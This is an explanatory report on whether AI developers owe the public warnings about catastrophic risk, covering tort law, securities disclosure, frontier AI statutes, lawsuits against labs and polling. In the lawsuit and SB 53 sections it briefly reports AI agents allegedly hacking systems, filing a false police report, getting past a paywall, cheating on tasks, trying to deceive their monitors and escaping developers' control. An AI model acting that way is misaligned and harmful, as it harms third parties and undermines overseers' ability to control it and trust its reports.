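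The main argument against having chatbot companies report threats is the number of users. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, and each week one in 100,000 of them writes something that sounds like a threat. The company would make 5,000 reports a week, nearly all of them about novelists, angry teenagers and people having a bad day. A therapist, by contrast, knows the patient and can ask another question. Many people, including some who would otherwise have calmed down, might also stop confiding in a chatbot that could send the police to their door.

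A narrower duty would avoid much of this. A woman identified as Doe has sued OpenAI for failure to warn, among other claims, over a user who she alleges was stalking her with ChatGPT's encouragement. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, she says that she sent the company a notice of abuse, and that it called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but then did nothing to restrict his account. If this is true, she had told OpenAI who was in danger.

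*Tarasoff* fits AGI in some ways. A lab has far more control over a model than a therapist has over a patient, since it trained the model and can switch it off. And if the danger is extinction, there is no doubt about who the victims would be. But judges require an identifiable victim partly because a warning to one person can be useful. Tatiana Tarasoff, for example, could have stayed with relatives. A court would doubt the usefulness of a warning to the whole world, as with a warning to all the parents in the neighbourhood, unless it gave some weight to what people can do together as voters. Courts have not usually thought it was their job to consider that.

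### What a reasonable investor would want to know

Companies that sell shares to the public have to publish their material risks. The US Supreme Court explained materiality in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). Basic had publicly denied merger talks that were under way, and shareholders who had sold their shares too cheaply sued. The court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly altered the total mix of available information. For an event that may or may not happen, judges weigh its probability against its magnitude.

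The test measures magnitude for the company and its investors, so it can understate a catastrophic risk to the public. Shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth, however much damage the company does to everyone else. Anthropic, for example, hopes for a valuation of up to $1.02 trillion. A 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction would amount to eight million expected deaths, but at that valuation shareholders would lose only about $1 billion in expectation. That is 0.1% of the company's value, and an investor could reasonably worry more about the price of electricity.

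At a 10% risk, the expected loss would be about $100 billion, which any investor would want to know about. Anthropic's filing mentions existential risk but not its probability. The court in *Basic* also said that silence is not misleading unless the company has a duty to speak, so a company is often free to say nothing outside its required filings. A company with no publicly traded securities, such as OpenAI, usually doesn't have to make such filings.

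Defenders of this system argue that harm to other people eventually costs the company money, through lawsuits, fines or lost customers, and so ends up in the filings. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, a preprint from November, tested whether it does. From three public databases, they collected 9,001 incidents since 2016 in which AI had caused harm. They also collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies involved in at least one incident, and sorted both incidents and filings into 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from before and after the event, so they could check whether the company had ever disclosed that type of risk.

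| Did the company disclose the type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only beforehand | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Filings by Alphabet, Google's parent company, had covered the type of risk in the student's case, but they did not cover the harm to the Turkish press before or after it happened.

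Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation or the concentration of power. The 2% figure rose little even as AI disclosures overall became far more common. The researchers suggest that people who suffer discrimination or a breach of privacy can complain or sue, which makes these harms expensive for the company, whereas harm to society seldom gives any one person a claim.

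Tesla fits this explanation. It had already disclosed the relevant type of risk for 93% of its incidents, many of them crashes involving driver assistance, compared with 41% at Meta. But the researchers could see only what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost them, so they cannot rule out that companies also left out some expensive harms.

The figures probably overstate how much the companies disclosed. A general warning that AI may produce harmful content counted as disclosure of the type of risk, even if the company never mentioned the incident. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the specific incidents. Claude models did most of the sorting, but they agreed closely with a human coder on a sample of 100 incidents. Media coverage is a bigger source of error, because the databases miss whatever journalists do not report. The study also leaves out OpenAI, although the databases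 link it to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

Nobody can use past incidents to test how companies disclose the risk of extinction. Unlike most harms to the public, extinction would also destroy the company, which may be why it appears in Anthropic's filing at all. But the study is evidence against relying on investors to bring out the dangers that companies impose on other people, because for 365 incidents, the passages that disclosed the risk described harm only to the company.

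European lawmakers have tried a different approach called double materiality, which requires a company to report both how the world affects its profits and how it affects other people, even if the harm to them never costs it anything. This comes closer to a duty to the public than anything in American securities law. But the EU's reporting standards cover ten subjects, including climate change and workers, and none is specifically about AI.

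### What frontier AI laws make public

Several legislatures have written rules specifically for AI developers. These rules require some public disclosure, but they tend to have developers report the most alarming information to officials instead.

| Law | What developers must publish | What goes to officials |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Risks from models used inside the company, and critical safety incidents |
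| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Information about safety protocols | Safety incidents, within 72 hours |
| The EU's AI Act, for the most capable general models | A summary of the content used for training | Serious incidents and technical documentation |

California's law is the most relevant to a duty to warn because it explicitly addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a type of "foreseeable and material risk" (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). When large developers release a new frontier model, they must publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). They must also send confidential summaries on internal models to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

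Developers must report incidents to the same office. These include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, loss of control of a model that causes injury or death, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer to get around its controls. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that the notice must give the date, a short, plain description and the reasons the incident qualifies. A developer normally has 15 days to report. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, but SB 53 does not require it to tell the people at risk. The Office will publish an anonymised annual summary of the incidents, which will be useful to researchers but too late to serve as a warning.

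A lab could also comply with SB 53 without ever publishing an estimate of the chance of human extinction. Large developers write their own frameworks and choose how to assess risk. A lab might report that a model falls below its threshold for helping with biological weapons without disclosing that its leaders expect a one-in-four chance of disaster from building AGI. Developers may also redact the published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as the law firm ZwillGen notes.

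California's SB 53 bans companies from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Late in the drafting, legislators exempted statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, according to the California Assembly committee analysis. An executive who honestly puts the risk at 25% and can explain why should therefore have nothing to fear from the ban, and neither should one who sincerely and reasonably thinks the danger is small. A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's New AI Law, Does* worried that the ban would lead companies to avoid the subject, since a company that says nothing in interviews can't say anything false. That risk is real, but the exemption makes it smaller than it looks.

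The same late changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Members of the public can complain if they think a lab has broken SB 53, but only the attorney general can seek the penalty. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law with its latest release, which the company disputed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

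New York's law follows California's fairly closely. Its main addition is an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will oversee large developers and publish annual reports.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include loss of control, and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that providers of high-risk systems, such as software for choosing job applicants, report serious incidents to national authorities and not to the public. The Act requires a lab to publish a summary of its model's training data, mainly so that copyright holders can protect their rights, but does not require it to publish its estimate of whether the model could help cause a catastrophe. A voluntary code of practice asks for public summaries of safety reports,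 but only where these are necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

Congress had passed no comparable law by early December 2026. The three frontier AI bills then pending will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends on January 3. According to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Democrats, who won back control of Congress in November, have stressed the need to regulate the industry. New versions of the bills therefore seem likely. One proposal would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits. An audit would be better evidence than a lab's own word, but it would warn the public only if someone published the findings.

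### The nonprofits' suit against five AI companies

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court. The plaintiffs are the consumer group Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* sets out the allegations, and no court has yet ruled on them.

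The plaintiffs allege that the companies are building systems that they do not fully understand, cannot reliably control and have no realistic plan to make safe. They cite the Hugging Face break-in and several smaller incidents in which, they say, AI agents tried to hack a New Mexico university's digital library, gave the Philadelphia police a false report, and got past a paywall to reach vote-count data from the state of Georgia.

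Much of the complaint consists of the companies' own warnings. The plaintiffs quote Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", Elon Musk's phrase "civilization destruction", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". They also cite Anthropic's admission to investors that the world's insurers might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe, and even a line about keeping control of superintelligence from Mark Zuckerberg's August essay. The plaintiffs also point to employees who resigned in protest. One of them, former OpenAI safety official David Robinson, described risks much larger than a nuclear power station meltdown, according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*.

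The plaintiffs summarise these quotations by saying that the companies assign "terrifying and intolerably high odds" to extreme devastation, including the death of every human being. That claim is stronger than the quotations support. Dario Amodei is the only person quoted in the complaint's introduction who gives a number, and his 25% is the chance that AI goes "really, really badly", which could mean something short of extinction. Altman's remark is more than ten years old, and he went on to predict that there would be great companies in the meantime. Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices* reported that a class action over data collection had already quoted the remark in 2023 and asked for a temporary freeze.

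California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and lets a court order a company to stop them. The plaintiffs argue that the labs violate it by creating a public nuisance, meaning an interference with the health, safety or property of many people, such as a factory polluting a town's air. According to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026), they also rely on the state's policies of promoting safe frontier AI and protecting computers from unauthorised access. They also cite a California law that bars a developer from arguing in its defence that its AI acted autonomously.

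This approach avoids some of the problems with product liability, because the plaintiffs need not have bought anything and a judge can stop a nuisance before the worst harm occurs. But private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property themselves. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy.

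Whether the danger counts as a nuisance is much less certain. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes when they knew it was harmful. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to extend nuisance law to the marketing of opioids, saying that such policy was for legislators to make. Judges have also traditionally wanted strong evidence that a future harm will happen before they forbid the conduct that might cause it, and even on Amodei's figures, things will probably go well. The break-ins help the plaintiffs on this point because they have already happened, but a false police report is a weak basis for halting AI development.

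The plaintiffs nonetheless want a halt. They seek an immediate injunction against developing or deploying any system more capable than each company's best current model. They also want the court to stop AI systems from autonomously directing AI research, according to Nagle, in *Just the Docs*. They therefore side with Häggström. They call the labs "frank" about where AI leaves society and do not accuse them of failing to warn anybody.

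Meta declined to comment on the day the nonprofits sued, and the other four defendants did not immediately respond, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The obvious defence is that the danger is too speculative for a court to act on, but Anthropic could hardly argue this without contradicting its chief executive. The plaintiffs wrote that the defendants are "not wrong" about the risk, so the companies may be the only side that wants to downplay it in court.

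The suit could also make labs less willing to warn anyone in future. If frank remarks become evidence, cautious lawyers will advise executives to stop making them. When someone falls on a broken staircase and the owner then repairs it, California law does not let the injured person use the repair to prove negligence, because owners might otherwise leave their stairs broken. Legislators could protect honest warnings about AI in a similar way, but a warning about AGI does not reduce the danger as a repair does. If a lab's warnings could never be used against it in court, it might find it too easy to warn people and carry on building AGI.

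### California's suit against OpenAI

Four days after the nonprofits sued, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought a narrower case against OpenAI alone. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that his office accuses the company of having "misled and endangered the public" by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Bonta alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment.

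Bonta makes two claims against OpenAI, one for public nuisance and one under the Unfair Competition Law. The second includes an allegation of deception. Bonta says OpenAI promised safety while developing models that cheat on tasks, try to deceive the systems monitoring them and attack other companies' computers, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In June, Florida's attorney general similarly alleged that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT despite knowing its dangers, though that accusation is mainly about the product's effect on its users.

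If Bonta wins the deception claim, labs will have a strong legal reason not to be more reassuring than their evidence justifies. But a rule against misleading people doesn't require a company to speak. A lab that had never made the public any promises about safety would have little to fear from a claim like this, even if it were just as dangerous.

The state also complains that it does not know how much OpenAI has left out. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Reuters had counted just over 15 disclosed incidents involving the company by the end of September. The two figures may not measure the same thing, and OpenAI's figure includes incidents that were not cyberattacks. Bonta's office says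 OpenAI has still not answered detailed questions about the incidents it reported.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state seemed to be singling the company out for a problem that every major lab has found. He pointed to OpenAI's new safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it had published since July. In September the company had also adopted a framework for disclosing incidents, in which it promises to lean towards openness even when unsure how significant an incident is. But CNA noted that OpenAI and other companies had often disclosed breakouts late.

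Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits it made through them, and pay a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalty would be at most only $200,000. The total might be very large if the court instead counted, for example, each person who read a misleading statement. An order to change its practices would matter more in either case, because it could require OpenAI to report future incidents to the public, and no frontier AI law in California yet requires that.

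## What public warnings have been found to change

A duty to warn doesn't depend entirely on whether warnings work, since someone with an untreatable disease may still have a right to know about it. But the duty would be much harder to defend if warnings did harm. Critics suspect that talk of extinction distracts people from present problems, wears out their patience or draws more companies into the race. Researchers have tested some of these suspicions, and the events of September 2026 provide some evidence about the others.

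### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other worries

Many critics of the 2023 extinction statement expected it to distract people from harms that AI was already causing, such as biased decisions. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The experiments took place in the United States, except for half of the second, which took place in Britain.

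Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in writing quality. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years and how much they would matter.

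The table shows how far the extinction headlines moved the average rating, compared with no headlines.

| What participants rated | February 2024 (3,000 people) | May 2024 (3,000 people) | June 2024 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | Not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
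| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks a result that stayed statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and without the correction a few would probably have looked significant by chance.

The extinction headlines made people slightly more worried about extinction, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently make people less worried about anything else. The only sign of distraction was the fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not reappear in the June experiment, which Hoes and Gilardi ran partly to replicate the first two. With or without the headlines, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

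Surveying people right after they read a few headlines can't tell us much about the effect of months of news coverage. But a poll taken in September 2026, when extinction was widely covered in the news, is consistent with that result. About 8 in 10 American adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to prioritize protecting workers, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

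Institutions could still be distracted even if individuals aren't. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Unlike a newspaper reader, who can worry about two things at once, a ministry with a single AI team has to choose what the team works on. Congress, at least, does not seem to have dropped other AI issues. The law firm Crowell & Moring's list of the new Congress's likely AI priorities, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), includes data centres, workers' welfare and civil rights as well as the safety of frontier models.

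### Whether the September warnings changed people's minds

Pollsters surveyed Americans about AI several times around the resignations and essays of September 2026. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an earlier YouGov poll that provides a rough baseline. The other figures in the table come from Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* and the Los Angeles Times.

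| Pollster | When | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Data for Progress | Published September 9, 2026 | A bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | 68% for, 25% against |
| Public First | September 13–15, 2026 | The risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% at least a moderate risk |
| Public First | September 13–15, 2026 | Pausing AI development | 48% for, 31% against |
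| Ipsos | Four days to September 20, 2026 | Slowing AI development | 55% a good thing, 13% a bad thing |
| AP-NORC | September 2026 | The speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |

The 53% in 2025 and the 63% in 2026 come from different questions, one with the answer "somewhat likely" and the other with "a moderate risk", so the difference between them is not good evidence that Jacob Coxon and Dario Amodei changed public opinion. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might call it a moderate risk and also say that extinction is unlikely.

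The Data for Progress poll results are the hardest to attribute to the September warnings. Coxon posted late on September 8 and the results came out the next day, so nearly all of the roughly 1,300 voters must have answered before they could have heard of him. Two-thirds of them already supported the bill, as did 63% of Republicans. The September warnings did not persuade them, though earlier warnings and the break-in at Hugging Face may have helped.

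Ipsos asked one question both before and after Coxon's resignation. The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. The September poll had a margin of error of three percentage points. If the August poll was about as precise, the margin on the change is roughly four points, so the rise could easily be chance. The question was also about AI's present effects, so someone could become much more afraid of its future without changing their answer.

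The warnings reached the public. In the Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. Gabriel Alfour claimed earlier in the year that most laypeople had never heard of the risk of extinction. Even if that was true then, it probably isn't now. The 2023 statement apparently wasn't enough to make people aware, and it took a resignation, an essay by a chief executive and a great deal of press coverage to do so.

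Trust in AI companies was low in polls taken after the warnings, but the polls can't show whether the warnings lowered it. About 73% of respondents worried that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards.

Support for a remedy depended heavily on the wording. Far more people supported the Sanders–Casar bill than supported a pause in the Public First poll, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A politician could therefore find a majority for some kind of restraint, but not necessarily for any particular law.

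An experiment that showed a warning to a random subset of people and then asked everyone about policy could measure the warning's effect much better than any of these polls. Hoes and Gilardi asked some of their participants about petitions and AI policy, but their article focuses on distraction.

### Share prices on September 14

Amodei published his essay on a Saturday. The following Monday, Nvidia's stock fell 3%, AMD's 4% and Intel's 6%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose the same day.

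This pattern makes it fairly likely that the essay moved prices, because general nervousness about technology would not have divided companies so clearly by how a slowdown would affect them. A slower industry would buy fewer of Nvidia's chips, which would save Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet money. Software companies such as Adobe also gained, perhaps because, as International Business Times' *Global Tech Stocks Tumble as AI Leaders' Slowdown Warnings Spook Investors* suggested, slower AI progress would leave them with less competition.

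Shares in SoftBank, which owns part of OpenAI, fell 11%, but Sam Altman had said that OpenAI would not go public that year, which could also explain the drop. That was bad news for SoftBank regardless of extinction risk.

Investors seem to have reacted more to the proposed slowdown than to the danger, since a belief that AI would soon kill everyone would have given them no reason to prefer Microsoft to Nvidia. The falls in chip stocks are also weak evidence against the charge that warnings are marketing, at least for chip makers. Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet listed, so they had no public share price that could show the warnings' effect. Some chip stocks had recovered part of their losses by the end of the day, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Shares Slide 3.15% as Industry Calls to Slow AI Development*.

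### What Congress and the White House did next

Several of the bills that people now associate with the warnings predate them. Members of the House introduced the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, and Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their proposed ban on superintelligence on September 3. Two other House members announced the Stop Rogue AI Act the day after Coxon resigned, but they cited the Hugging Face break-in. WLRN reported that a group of senators was also working on a safety bill, but it was a revision of one from 2023.

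The warnings may still have encouraged the senators to act. Two days after Coxon's posts, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. But on September 16, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance of acting before the midterm elections as "essentially shut". By September 29, the same reporters' *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* reported that the talks had stalled.

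President Trump called talk of AI destroying the world a hoax, but two weeks later he signed a voluntary accord with the heads of six technology companies, including Amodei and Altman. The accord provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety. Amodei's essay had asked for outside evaluators, so the warnings may well have influenced the accord. But Trump could have signed it without accepting the warnings, because he already favoured letting the industry police itself.

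In an exit poll from November, when the Democrats won both houses of Congress, 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring. But the question combined AI with data centres, so the result doesn't distinguish voters who were angry about their electricity bills from those who feared extinction. Local ballot measures suggest that many voters were concerned about the local effects of data centres. Voters passed dozens of restrictions on them, mostly because of utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, as Landes noted in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*.

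*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI safety caucus after the election. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reported on December 4 that testimony by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had added to the sense of urgency, but that lawmakers still had no clear consensus on what a law should contain.

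Three months after Coxon resigned, Congress had passed no frontier AI law, and it is hard to identify a bill that exists because of him. But three months is a fairly short time for a legislature. Nat Purser, who works for a group that wants mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that she was more optimistic than a year earlier, partly because the public had become more engaged. Warnings could have contributed to that engagement even if no particular bill can be traced to them.

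The effect on other labs is much easier to establish. Altman made his promise to admit outside evaluators in a public reply to Amodei's essay, so the link between the two is clear.

### Tornado warnings and the boy who cried wolf

If AGI does not arrive when predicted, or arrives and kills nobody, people may stop listening to warnings about it. Weather forecasters have the same worry and far more data on it. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning no tornado follows in the warned area.

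In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes that struck parts of the United States with different false-alarm rates between 1986 and 2004. After allowing for other influences on casualties, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate, a fairly ordinary difference between places, was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths.

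Simmons and Sutter observed only casualties, and a later study of behaviour did not support the natural explanation for their results, that people stopped taking shelter after several false alarms. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern states and found that a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether its residents took protective action. Residents had little idea of the rate and generally thought the warnings more accurate than they were. Those who believed false alarms were common were actually more likely to take shelter.

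The two studies might both be right, since what people tell a survey about sheltering may differ from what they do when the siren sounds. It is also possible that tornadoes are deadlier in places with many false alarms for some other reason. I would not rely much on either study alone, and together they make the cry-wolf effect plausible but not certain.

A warning about AGI differs from a tornado warning in several ways. A tornado warning is over within an hour or so, and then everybody can see whether it was right. People in Oklahoma can hear dozens of them and learn from experience how seriously to take the next, but nobody would survive extinction to learn from it. Responding to a tornado warning also means only half an hour in the cellar, while slowing AI could delay useful medicines for years.

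What would count as a false alarm is also less clear. If a developer gives a 10% chance of catastrophe and nothing happens, many people will call it a false alarm, although the estimate may have been right. Amodei's warning that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months is easier to call wrong, because it has a date. But it applies only if companies fail to spend more time on safeguards, so if the internet survives, Amodei can credit the safeguards and Trump can call the warning a hoax, and neither will be able to prove he is right.

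The tornado figures do help answer a different objection, that nobody should warn about something that probably won't happen. If three in four tornado warnings are false, a warning means roughly a one in four chance of a tornado somewhere in the area, and few people think the weather service should keep quiet until it is sure. Amodei has given the same odds that AI's future goes "really, really badly".

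Forecasters can reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence before they warn. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, American forecasters adopted a higher threshold and, as a result, missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover. Simmons thought this could still be worthwhile, because people might take the remaining warnings more seriously. With tornadoes, forecasters can compare the lives lost either way and adjust the threshold, but nobody could do this after failing to warn of a catastrophe that caused human extinction.

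### Whether warnings about AGI helped to build it

The most serious charge against public warnings is that they make the danger worse. In 2023, Altman credited Eliezer Yudkowsky with accelerating AGI, saying that he had helped DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone took AGI seriously and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

Some evidence suggests that warnings about AI may have encouraged people to fund and start AI labs. Peter Thiel, who was already funding Yudkowsky's institute, became one of DeepMind's first investors. In 2014, Elon Musk said that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In May 2015, Altman told Musk in an email, later released in litigation between them, that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that it would be good for somebody other than Google to do it first. They announced OpenAI in December 2015.

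The email is better evidence than the 2023 remark because Altman wrote it while he was making the decision. It shows that fear of AGI was one of the reasons for founding OpenAI, but it doesn't show whether that fear made AGI arrive sooner. Google was already spending heavily on AI, and in 2017 its researchers, working on machine translation, published the design that modern language models depend on. Without Yudkowsky, the same discoveries might have come a little later from different companies.

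The claim about money is weaker. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper, suggests a simpler explanation for the investment boom: ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the rapid development that followed made people worry about extinction. The dates fit, since ChatGPT came out six months before the extinction statement. However, ChatGPT came from a company founded partly out of fear of AI, so early warnings could have contributed to the boom even if no investor read them.

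Several kinds of evidence could settle more of this:

- Letters and investment memos from 2010 to 2015 would show whether the founders and their backers mentioned the danger at the time, or only later, when it made a better story.
- A survey could ask researchers at the labs what first drew them to AGI, and what they would otherwise have worked on. If most would have gone into AI anyway, the warnings changed their employer more than the pace of the field.
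- An experiment could give some investors a warning about AGI and others a plain description of what it might do. If the warning attracted no more money than the description, the danger was not what attracted them.

The events of September 2026 are only weak evidence. Chip stocks fell, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. But on the same day Nvidia was reported to be discussing an investment of up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so Amodei's essay had evidently not deterred every investor. The talks presumably began before he published it, so they can't have been a result of it.

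Even if Altman is right about Yudkowsky, the early warnings reached a different audience than a public warning would. They circulated among programmers, philosophers and a few rich people, the people able to start a lab. A public warning would mostly reach people who can't build AGI but can vote for somebody who wants to restrain it.

Governments are the exception, since they could respond to a warning by racing each other. Trump replied in September, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to the Los Angeles Times. He had wanted to stay ahead of China long before Amodei's essay, so the essay didn't cause that ambition. If officials cite the labs' warnings when they ask for more money to build AI faster, that would suggest the warnings are encouraging a race.

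### Who should warn people, and in what words

None of these experiments and polls compared one speaker with another, so they don't show whether people are more likely to believe a chief executive, a junior researcher or an outside scientist. Testing that would require showing people the same warning attributed to different speakers. For now, low trust in AI companies is a reason for a lab not to rely on its own statements alone. The lab should still give the warning itself, because nobody else can say what its leaders believe, but it could let independent evaluators check the warning and publish their disagreements beside it.

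The lab should state the probability as a number, with a range and a time period, because words are too imprecise. In the Public First poll, 26% of people called the risk that AI destroys humanity moderate, and one of them may have meant 2% and another 40%. A number would also correct people who are too frightened. An honest warning from Anthropic would reassure the 17% who said in the same poll that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, because Amodei puts the chance of a future that goes really badly at one in four.

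A warning can look like a false alarm if the catastrophe doesn't happen, so a lab that puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% should also say that it probably won't happen, and describe what the lab would expect to see if the risk were rising or falling. People could then judge the warning by those signs instead of waiting to see whether the catastrophe happens. This probably wouldn't satisfy everyone who remembers a frightening headline, but it would give the lab a fair answer to them.

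It is hard to decide whether a warning should suggest something people can do. According to the Los Angeles Times, Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told reporters for the AP-NORC poll that he didn't know where AI would land and could do nothing to control it. A warning that leaves people feeling this way is of little use to them. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages centred on extinction have failed to produce lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger with their own lives. They report that concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health, and that a test with 1,063 people supported this. As campaigners who want to mobilise the public, they count a message that gets no response as a failure. A lab with a duty to warn can't just talk about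 jobs instead of extinction, because people would still not know that the lab's leaders think AI might kill them.

A lab can name an action in its warning without hiding the danger, and there is some reason to think this helps. The 2023 sentence named no specific action, so its signatories could go on as before. Amodei's essay called for outside evaluators, which gave Altman a specific proposal to agree to. But readers who dislike the proposed action may then dismiss the danger. To avoid this, the lab could use the warning to tell people where to find the bills before their legislature and how to question the officials responsible, and publish its opinion of those bills on a separate page.
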